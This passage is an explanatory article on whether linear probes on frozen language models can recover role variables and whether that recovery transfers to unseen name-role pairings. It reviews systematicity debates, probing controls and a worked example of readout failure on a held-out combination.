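# Recovering a variable from a frozen language model, and composing with it on unseen combinations

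## What it means to recover a variable and to compose with it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token it processes, each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. To find out what information an activation contains, researchers often fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the network's activations. A linear probe classifies an activation using a weighted sum of its entries. The network in these studies is frozen, which means that researchers leave its trained weights unchanged and fit only the probe, a prompt or some small added input.

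A structural variable describes how a sentence arranges its items. In "Mira lent Tom's bicycle to Jun while Ada watched", the variable is the role (lender, owner, borrower or onlooker), and the person who occupies a role is its filler. Probes do well on such variables. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews work in which probes recovered parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and semantic roles from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. A model with a readable role variable may still answer incorrectly when a pairing of person and role is new to it.

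### Four findings on one grid

An invented experiment uses those four roles and four names. A question about one of the people follows each sentence, such as "What part did Jun play?", and the correct answer might be "Jun was the borrower". Training covers twelve of the sixteen name-role pairings. It omits the four on the diagonal of the grid, so in training Mira never lends, Tom never owns, Jun never borrows and Ada never watches.

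| | Mira | Tom | Jun | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | held out | training | training | training |
| Owner | training | held out | training | training |
| Borrower | training | training | held out | training |
| Onlooker | training | training | training | held out |

Every role still appears in training with three names, and every name in three roles, so only the pairing is new in a held-out case. Of the 24 ways to assign four names to four roles, nine use none of the held-out pairings on the diagonal and can serve as training sentences. The sentence about Tom's bicycle is the only one that uses all four.

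"Training" means different things for different models. Experimenters who train a network from scratch choose which pairings it is trained on. With a frozen pretrained model, they choose only which pairings the probe is trained on, and the model itself may have already encountered text about many Miras lending things. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, conclude that the most demanding claims about generalisation may have to be limited to custom-trained models, because nobody can see what a large pretrained model was trained on.

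Let *h*(*r*, *n*) be the activation at the name in the question when person *n* fills role *r*. Let *g* be the probe, and let *f* be everything the model computes from that activation to its answer.

Recovery means that *g* returns *r* on new sentences built from the twelve training pairings, for example with a ladder in place of the bicycle. The probe's accuracy measures recovery.

Readout transfer means that the same *g*, without refitting, returns *r* on the four held-out pairings. The right baseline is a probe that detects only the name, rather than guessing at one in four. That probe could learn which three roles go with each name and score one in three on a balanced training set. It would score zero on the held-out pairings because it would have learned to rule them out, as with Jun as borrower.

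A model uses a variable causally if changing the variable inside the model changes the answer to match. To test this, an experimenter edits *h* so that it carries role *r′* instead of *r*, runs *f* on the edited vector, and counts how often the answer names *r′*. Millière describes an early case by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes text one word at a time. When the model got subject-verb agreement wrong, they nudged its activation so that a probe's prediction of grammatical number moved towards the correct value, and the model's agreement accuracy rose.

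A model composes systematically if *f*(*h*(*r*, *n*)) is the correct answer on the four held-out pairings and the model handles the same roles and names correctly elsewhere. This is measured by the model's own accuracy on the held-out pairings, without a probe or an edit.

Since *g* and *f* are different functions, success with one does not imply success with the other. A network could have a separate unit for each of the twelve training pairings. A linear probe would then recover the role perfectly by giving equal weight to the three units that share it, although the network has no unit for Jun as borrower. In another network, the activation could be the sum of a role part and a name part. The probe may transfer to all sixteen cells, but the later layers may still match the activation against twelve stored answers, in which case the model fails on the diagonal even though the activation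 contains the right information. Evidence that the model uses the variable causally does not show that it can compose with it either. An edit that changes Jun from owner to lender starts and ends among the twelve training pairings, so the stored answers are enough to make it work. Even a successful edit into a held-out cell shows only that *f* can handle a vector the experimenter built. The model may never produce that vector itself when it reads about Jun borrowing something.

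Systematic composition does not guarantee recovery either. Suppose a two-valued variable depends on whether two units have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two units separates matching signs from opposite ones, so a linear probe on them fails, but a later nonlinear layer can still compute the distinction. A probe may also fail because it is applied to the wrong layer or token.

The phrase "a basis for generalising" is therefore ambiguous when applied to a stable role direction in the activations. It can mean that an outside readout can generalise along that direction, which is a claim about *g*, or that the model's own computation uses the direction to generalise, which is a claim about *f*. Evidence for the claim about *g* is much easier to get, and it is easily mistaken for evidence for the claim about *f*.

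### The argument from systematicity

The worry about unseen combinations goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), which criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple linked units. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised parts of a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but a speaker of the language can always understand both. They called this property systematicity.

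They explained this by proposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. Anyone who has the parts and can combine them can therefore think both thoughts. A symbolic system has this property automatically because it operates on expressions with parts. In a connectionist network, the states that represent the two thoughts need not share any parts, so nothing in the architecture explains why the two abilities occur together. They inferred that the mind, described at the psychological level, is not a connectionist network.

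One of their examples, which fits the grid closely, is a network that represents the thought by atomic features such as "John-as-agent" and "the-girl-as-patient". "John-as-agent" is no more related to "John-as-patient" than to anything else, so there is no reason to expect that a network that can represent John in one role can also represent him in the other. On the grid, this code has sixteen unrelated features, and training twelve of them doesn't help the network learn the remaining four.

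Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, and denied only that it would then replace the symbolic account. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, rejected their conclusion but took the problem seriously, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) recount in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. He proposed networks that bind each role vector to its filler vector by a tensor product, which gives a distributed code something like constituents. Other critics doubted that people are as systematic as the argument requires.

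### Behaviour and representation

Later work in machine learning mostly turned the 1988 argument into a test of outputs. Vegner and colleagues object that such tests measure behavioural systematicity, a pattern of correct performance on new combinations, while the argument concerned representational systematicity, a property of the internal states that produce the performance. They compare this to the linguist's distinction between competence and performance, since a system may have the competence but fail to show it because of noise or some limit elsewhere.

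Systematic composition, as defined on the grid, is a behavioural finding. The other findings are evidence about representation, but none is conclusive. Millière, following philosophical work on representation, holds that an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information for the task, and the system could misrepresent the feature. Recovery provides evidence about the first condition, and interventions provide evidence about the other two. All three conditions can hold within the twelve training pairings.

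Behavioural results also depend heavily on the test. Vegner and colleagues use a scale from Robert Hadley (1994). Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word is in a position it already occupied in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training. If each role has its own place in the sentence, the diagonal of the grid tests strong systematicity, leaving embedding aside, whereas a new arrangement of training pairings tests only the weak kind. By their analysis, many published benchmarks test less than strong systematicity. Failures can also be misleading. Certain models appeared unable to handle new structures on COGS, a benchmark in which a model must give the logical form of a sentence. The same models did much better on ReCOGS, a revision that changed the notation of the answers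 but not their meaning.

A model that fails a sound test either lacks systematic representations or has them but does not use them. Vegner and colleagues cite Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) as an example of the second case. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture of current language models, on a task built from recombinable hidden variables. The variables could be decoded from the model, but it still failed on unfamiliar tasks. It succeeded only after the researchers added a component that took the decoded variables explicitly as input.

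### The dispute over meta-learning

Lake and Baroni (2023) make the best-known claim to have answered the 1988 argument, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, from scratch on 100,000 such tasks, called episodes. Each episode had its own miniature language, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network received a few worked examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the right circles. Its weights were frozen during testing, so it could learn each new language only from the examples in its input.

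Twenty-five people did the same task and gave the exact algebraic answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic training run reached 100% when the network gave its best response, and 82.4% when the researchers sampled its responses. On a benchmark split that introduces the verb "jump" in a single example and then tests it in combinations, the error rate with meta-learning was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network without it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* uses a similar grid, and its meta-trained network did well on pairings of colour and animal that were left out of its study examples.

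Lake and Baroni report that their method works on new questions when the episode resembles the training episodes, but fails when the episode is of an unfamiliar kind. Its error rate was 100% on benchmark tests with longer outputs or more complex sentence structures.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, ignoring which word carries which label. This overlap weakens the validation scores as evidence, but it does not affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni kept that test language out of training under a stricter rule that accounted for relabelling. The network's worst episode is more telling. It got only 41% of answers right and confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

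Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random instructions in the test language and ran each under every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one instruction, its accuracy was 16% when yellow was the held-out colour and 62% when green was, although the choice of colour should make no difference. The network could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times. When they retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle that length. These results show that the network is not "perfectly systematic". They acknowledge that they did not test people on the new instructions, so how the network compares with humans on them remains open.

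They also object that a network can get every answer right without meeting the challenge, which they take to be explaining why minds that can think one thought can always think its rearrangement. They illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences, built from two names and one relation. A speaker could use this language with only a list of the four sentences, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will be right on the next unseen pairing can set this objection aside. But the example shows that we can learn little about a system's internal parts from correct output alone.

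Lake has since joined Griffiths and colleagues in a broader defence, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They accept that neural networks still compose less well than people, but judge the gap "smaller than ever before". They add that people also follow rules imperfectly, so perfect systematicity is the wrong standard for a model of the mind. Much like their opponents, they want researchers to examine successful networks' internal representations and intervene on them, to find out whether those networks implement a traditional symbolic system, something very different, or, as they think more likely, something in between.

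## What a linear probe shows

Most probing studies follow the same steps. The experimenter first collects examples, which for the lending sentences would each include a person to ask about and a label for that person's role. The experimenter then chooses which layer and token to read. A role may be readable at only some layers, so researchers often fit a separate probe at each one. The choice of token matters because most current language models process text from left to right. The activation at "Mira", the first word of the sentence, cannot reflect anything that comes later, so a probe there cannot distinguish whether she lends or borrows. The name in the question is a better place to read because it comes after the whole sentence. Other studies read at the last token or average over all tokens.

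The experimenter then runs the frozen model on every example, saves the activation at the chosen place and fits the probe. For an activation *h* with *d* entries and *m* possible roles, a linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *A* has one row of *d* weights for each role and *b* has one constant for each role. The softmax function turns the *m* weighted sums into probabilities. Fitting means choosing *A* and *b* so that the correct roles in the training examples get high probabilities, often with a penalty on large weights. The probe's answer *g*(*h*) is the role with the highest probability. For a continuous variable *z*, such as an object's position, the probe is a linear regression, *ẑ* = *Ah* + *b*. Its usual score is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean.

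The last step is to score the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed these steps with OLMo-2 1B, an open language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The probe had to pick out the morally loaded sentence in pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy across the 16 layers reached about 95% after 4,000 training steps and then hardly changed for the next 32,000. But a probe can tell "betrayed" from "greeted" because they are different words, without any notion of morality, so the high accuracy does not show that the model had learned to represent something moral that early.

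### Cues in the text

The standard check is a text-only baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the common version, which counts the words in each text and gives less weight to those that occur in most texts (TF-IDF). A classifier of the same kind as the probe then predicts the label from these weighted counts instead of the activations. The study probed for unsafe prompts and compared its probes with the best of four text-only classifiers, one that used short sequences of characters.

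Such baselines can score well above chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), the task was to sort questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Word counts alone reached 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 of a language model identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. That is more than 50 points above chance but only nine above word counts, which reached 54.6%. In the same study, refitting the probe on shuffled labels gave 10.6%, which is about chance. Shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels, so this check can't show whether the probe relies on surface cues.

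In Reblitz-Richardson's study, word counts scored 0.86 on the morally loaded verbs, 0.80 on positive and negative adjectives, 0.63 on a harder moral set and 0.59 on grammaticality. The probes reached 70% accuracy in nearly that order during training, so the timing may reflect vocabulary more than anything the model learned about morals. The harder set kept the verb fixed and varied a mild word, as in giving the last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Reblitz-Richardson also fitted the probe on three types of such sentences and tested it on a fourth with almost none of the same contrasting words, and the result is much better evidence than the 95%. The probe still scored 0.848, while a word-count classifier fell to 0.598.

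Another approach is to write examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which abilities a query requires. On the misleading queries, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on the property that the wording disguised. Text classifiers, including one that used sentence embeddings from a separate model, were about 62% accurate.

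In the lending sentences, word counts would be too weak a baseline. All four names occur in every sentence, so the counts show only which name the question asks about, which gives an accuracy of one in three. But the word before each name identifies its role. The lender comes first, "lent" precedes the owner, "to" precedes the borrower and "while" precedes the onlooker. If the model merely carried the preceding word forward, a probe could score perfectly, even on the held-out pairings. Adding sentences such as "Jun borrowed Tom's bicycle from Mira while Ada watched" makes this cue unreliable, because the borrower now comes first.

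### The probe's own capacity

With four roles and activations of 1,000 entries, a probe has 4,004 adjustable numbers. Given enough examples, it may learn the labels from anything the activation contains, such as the identity of the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this, using part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag, drawn at the frequencies of the real ones, and keeps it wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

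"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tests probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are poor evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo, because a probe that size can memorise almost the whole vocabulary. Linear probes also memorise a good deal. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which limits it to ten directions of the activation, lowered its accuracy to 64.0% on the random tags and by 0.2 points on the real ones.

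Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes on that layer rely on it more.

The control-task method assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after testing a method that fits a prompt instead of a classifier. The prompting method got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective method in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. An activation contains information about which word it belongs to, so any method that extracts this information can do well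 on the control task. The problem is extreme in the grid, which has only four names. Any probe that can tell them apart can memorise four random roles, so selectivity would be near zero however well the model represented the real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Memorising takes extra bits, so the score accounts for the probe's complexity. On the same tagging task, the paper reported that these scores do not need the careful tuning that accuracy and selectivity require.

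Control tasks remain useful when they target a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes on frozen Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

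### Untrained networks

Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, with its weights at their random starting values, shows what the probe can recover without the network having learned anything. Much of the input is still recoverable, because random weights scramble it without erasing it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It argues that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a randomised network instead of with guessing, and it reports that doing so removes some findings and shrinks many others. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a graph network that generates molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every chemical property. For drug-likeness,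 the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked probes over the course of language model training and found that they could already read comparisons between numbers at step 0, with scores of 0.86 to 0.89. This is probably because the test pairs reuse individual numbers from the training pairs. A probe can assign each number token its own value and compare the two values, even if the network does not encode which number is larger. The study therefore does not count these scores as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

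Training does make a difference to how well a linear probe recovers who did what to whom. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers from scratch on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. The probe's task was to mark the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" They scored the overlap with the correct words by F1, from 0 to 100. The probe scored between 24 and 26 on untrained networks. On the trained and frozen networks, it scored 36 for the smallest and 45 for the largest. Fine-tuning all the weights on the task gave 45 for the smallest and 66 for the largest.

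In the frozen condition, they still trained the token embeddings, the vectors that feed the first layer, along with the probe, because the models had never used the separator token to divide a question from a sentence. They did the same for the untrained baseline, so the gap of 12 to 19 points still reflects what the trained layers contribute. Separate probes on the original activations, with the embeddings unchanged, scored only between 10 and 26, although they had just 500 training examples. Role information is therefore present after ordinary training on text, but it is far from complete in these small models.

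Training may have added something useful even when a probe does equally well on an untrained network, because the two probes may succeed in different ways. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, almost the same as probes on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. Probes on the untrained network apparently relied on word identity, which was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned.

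### Variables the task does not need

A variable can pass all these checks without affecting what the model does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. They then froze the encoders and probed them for tense. For an encoder that adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.20% after training on the past-tense set and 82.36% after training on the mixed set. For one of their LSTM encoders, it was 78.44% and 80.43%. Probes for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object gave similar results.

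Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors at the encoders' input. With random starting vectors and the full training set, accuracy on tense fell from 83.74% to 60.14% for the encoder that adds up word vectors. Even with random vectors, the encoders trained only on the past tense did as well as the others, and both groups stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance.

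Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy cannot identify the information a model relies on. Their encoders are much older than current language models and their probe had a hidden layer, so their percentages may not apply to linear probes on current models. But their reasoning still applies, because training puts no particular pressure on a network to discard information it doesn't need. A claim that a model uses the information therefore still requires an intervention.

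### Why enough random features make a variable readable

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains the untrained-network results mathematically by applying a classical result about random features to probing. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation for input *x*, and suppose that each of its *d* entries is a function of *x* drawn at random from a large family, such as cosines with random frequencies. Let *z*(*x*) be *k* variables that describe the input.

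Suppose each variable equals a weighted average over the whole family of functions. A linear probe has access to only *d* of them, but it can use the same weights on those *d* and take their average. This works like an opinion poll, in that the average over a random sample is close to the average over the population, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*. If no function in the family exceeds *K* in size and the root mean square of the weights is at most *R*, the expected squared error over all *k* variables is at most *kK*²*R*²/*d*. It follows that a linear probe with mean squared error no greater than *ε* exists, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, whenever

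*d* ≥ *kK*²*R*² / (*εδ*)

For two variables with *K* = *R* = 1, an error of 0.05 and a 10% chance of failure, 400 random features are enough, even if the network has learned nothing about *z*. But the number needed grows with *R*, which measures how hard the variable is to build from the random functions. *R* may be small for a simple property of the input, but for who did what to whom across varied sentences, it could be so large that no realistic layer would have enough entries. The proposition therefore doesn't show that every successful probe is trivial, and Kutluozen and colleagues treat where real networks fall as an empirical question.

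They contrast two kinds of representation that a probe cannot distinguish. In what they call a linear world model, most of the variation in the activations is a linear function of *z*. In a kernel machine, *z* can be read along a few directions, but most of the variation is something else, often a nonlinear function of the input. They propose further tests on the activations as a whole.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around. It fits a linear map from the variables to the activation and asks how much of the activation's variance the map explains:

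*R*²(reverse) = 1 − E‖*h* − (*Bz* + *c*)‖² / E‖*h* − E*h*‖²

Here E is the average over inputs, and *B* and *c* are the best-fitting matrix and constant. If an activation has 768 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and two of them are the variables, an ordinary probe recovers both variables perfectly. The forward *R*² is then 1, but the reverse *R*² is 2/768, or about 0.003. Two variables can explain variance along at most two directions, so the reverse *R*² can't exceed the share of total variance in the activation's two leading directions. With *k* independent variables, the ceiling is the share in the *k* leading directions. Dividing the reverse *R*² by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

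Spectral concentration measures where in the activation the variables lie. It takes the leading directions of variation, as many as there are independent variables, rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of each is a linear function of *z*. The remaining test, transfer to a new condition, checks whether a probe fitted on images in one visual style works on images in another. (Transfer to held-out combinations is a related test with its own literature.) A linear world model should score high on all of these tests, so a low score rules one out, though high scores are not enough to establish one.

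### A simulation and six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a case where they knew the answer. They drew two variables at random, converted them into 256 cosine functions with random frequencies, and fed these to a small network with 1,024 features. A linear function of the two variables explains only about a quarter of the variance in the cosines, so recovering the variables is not trivial. They trained the network, together with a linear readout, to output the two variables. They trained one version with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and another without it.

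The forward *R*² was 1.000 with and without weight decay, but the reverse *R*² was 0.9935 with it and 0.7841 without it. The paper's hypothesis is that reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so penalising those weights pushes the variables into the leading directions. The untrained network's forward *R*² also came close to 1 once it had about 100 features, while its reverse *R*² levelled off near 0.2. The theory had predicted that the reverse *R*² would fall towards zero, and the paper attributes the difference to a finite network not quite meeting the theory's assumptions. Spectral concentration separated trained from untrained networks less cleanly at large widths. The untrained network's score rose from 0.16 with four features to 0.71 with 1,024.

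They then tested six pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches and are not language models. One of them, CLIP, was trained with captions, but the probes read only its image encoder. The images were computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a Wild West style, and the variables were the 12 coordinates of their positions. Each cell of the table gives the result for the pretrained network first, then for an untrained copy.

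| Model | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
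| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training clearly added structure. Probes work fairly well on the untrained networks, but positions account for almost none of the variance in those networks' activations. The pretrained networks reach only about a quarter to two fifths of the ceiling, well short of a linear world model. Within the DINOv3 family, positions become easier to read as the models grow but account for a smaller share of the activation. Transfer between styles is partial, and CLIP's untrained copy does nearly as well as CLIP itself. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the two pretrained models tested reached 0.28 to 0.36 of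 the ceiling, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 without training.

The untrained baseline's score depends on how researchers fit the probe. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the untrained DINOv3 base model had a forward *R*² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66, because the untrained activations have much less variance and the fixed penalty had restricted the probe too much.

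Reverse predictivity can also mislead. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on black, pretrained DINOv3 had a higher forward score than its untrained copy (0.42 against 0.16) but a lower reverse score (0.09 against 0.61). Much of the difference between these images is in position and size, and the untrained network's activations varied along only about two directions, so those variables explained a large share of the activations' variance without any learning. On two of the six combinations of model and test set in this part of the study, recoding the variables reversed which network scored higher.

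One of their smaller experiments comes closer to the problem of roles and fillers. When the image contained a single cartoon face, a linear probe on DINOv3 recovered the face's geometry almost perfectly. When it contained two faces, each with its own attributes, the forward *R*² stayed below about 0.45 for every variable. The probe could not reliably match attributes to the right face.

Kutluozen and colleagues expect the tests to apply unchanged to language models but have not run them on any. A low reverse score for a role variable would need careful interpretation, because the role could account for a tiny share of the activation's variance even in a model that relies on it for every answer. Four roles can vary along at most three directions, and the activation at a name also supports predictions about everything else in the text.

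## When a readable variable carries over to unseen combinations

A probe can recover a variable without error on the combinations it was trained on and still get it wrong on a new one, even when a single entry of the activation holds the variable exactly. Many readouts usually fit the training data equally well but can give different values on combinations missing from that data. Whether the probe transfers depends on which of these readouts the fitting method produces.

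### An example with four coordinates

The following example is an illustration made for this text. Two factors, *a* and *b*, each take the value +1 or −1. On the lending sentences, *a* might distinguish lenders from borrowers and *b* might distinguish Mira from Jun. The activation has four coordinates:

*h* = (*a*, *b*, *k*·*ab*, 1)

The first two coordinates hold the factors *a* and *b*. The third is a conjunctive component, which means it depends on the pairing of *a* and *b* in a way that no sum of separate contributions from each can reproduce. *k* sets the size of this component. The constant last coordinate lets a readout add a fixed amount to its output.

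A readout that uses only the first coordinate returns *a* on all four combinations, whatever *k* is. But the experimenter might fit the readout on only three of them.

| *a* | *b* | Activation | Correct output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, *k*, 1) | +1 | training |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −*k*, 1) | +1 | training |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −*k*, 1) | −1 | training |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, *k*, 1) | −1 | held out |

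Fitting the training combinations exactly gives three equations for the four weights:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *kw*₃ + *w*₄ = 1

*w*₁ − *w*₂ − *kw*₃ + *w*₄ = 1

−*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *kw*₃ + *w*₄ = −1

Adding the first two equations gives *w*₁ + *w*₄ = 1, which leaves *w*₂ + *kw*₃ = 0. Adding the first and third gives *w*₂ + *w*₄ = 0. This leaves one free number, *u*, and the weights are *w*₁ = 1 − *u*, *w*₂ = −*u*, *w*₃ = *u*/*k* and *w*₄ = *u*. Every value of *u* fits the training data perfectly, and *u* = 0 is the readout that uses only the first coordinate.

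Common fitting methods prefer the solution with the smallest norm, which is the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Counting the weight on the constant coordinate, that sum is

(1 − *u*)² + *u*² + *u*²/*k*² + *u*² = 1 − 2*u* + (3 + 1/*k*²)*u*²

It is smallest at *u* = 1/(3 + 1/*k*²), which is not zero. On the held-out combination the readout gives −(1 − *u*) + *u* + *u* + *u*, or −1 + 4*u*, so

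output = −1 + 4/(3 + 1/*k*²)

| Size of the conjunctive component, *k* | Output on the held-out combination (correct: −1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.23 |

On the unseen combination, a classifier that uses the sign is right at *k* = 0.5, favors neither class at *k* = 1, and is wrong at *k* = 2. It is perfect on new examples of the three training combinations at all three values of *k*, so a recovery test can't distinguish these cases.

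The error comes from other cues to *a* in the training data. There, *b* = −1 and *ab* = +1 each occur only with *a* = +1, and *a* is +1 in two of the three cases, which gives the constant a positive weight. On the held-out combination, each of these cues adds *u* to the sum in the wrong direction. The smallest-norm solution uses them because spreading the weight over several coordinates gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one. A large *k* makes this worse, since a small weight on a large coordinate has a large effect. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a classifier probe, has the same problem when the weights have no penalty and the constant is treated as an ordinary coordinate, because gradient descent then converges to a readout in the same direction.

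Transfer can therefore fail even when the activation has a usable direction for the variable. Including the fourth combination in training forces *u* to be zero, which makes the readout correct everywhere.

### Which tasks a linear readout can extend

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out what linear readouts can do on a class of fixed representations. In this class, the dot product of two inputs' representations depends only on how many components the inputs share. The four-coordinate code belongs to this class, since its dot product is 3 + *k*² for identical inputs, 1 − *k*² for inputs that share one component, and *k*² − 1 for inputs that share none. An infinitely wide network with random weights preserves this property if its input has it.

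A linear readout trained by gradient descent from zero weights depends on the representation only through these similarities. The table of similarities is called a kernel, and Lippl and Stachenfeld call the representation and its readout together a kernel model. Their main theorem is that the output of such a model is always a sum of values, one for each component of the input and one for each combination of its components that occurred together in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. With two components, the output on a training input is

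*f* = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The last term can take any value for each training pair, so the model can fit any training labels. A held-out pair has no such term, so its output is only *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂).

This rules out some tasks however good the representation is. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model must judge whether two items belong to the same class. The training pairs are enough to work out the classes, but they leave out two matching pairs, A with C and D with F, and two non-matching pairs, A with F and D with C. The outputs for the two matching pairs add up to *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(C) + *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(F). The outputs for the two non-matching pairs add up to the same total, so the model cannot score both matching pairs above both non-matching ones. By contrast, the model can rank items, because it can give each item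 a value and compare two items by subtracting their values.

Under the theorem, a probe for a single component, such as the role in a role-name pairing, can in principle transfer to unseen combinations on this kind of representation. A correct readout needs only a value for each role and nothing for the name. But gradient descent may not find a correct readout even when one exists, and Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this can happen.

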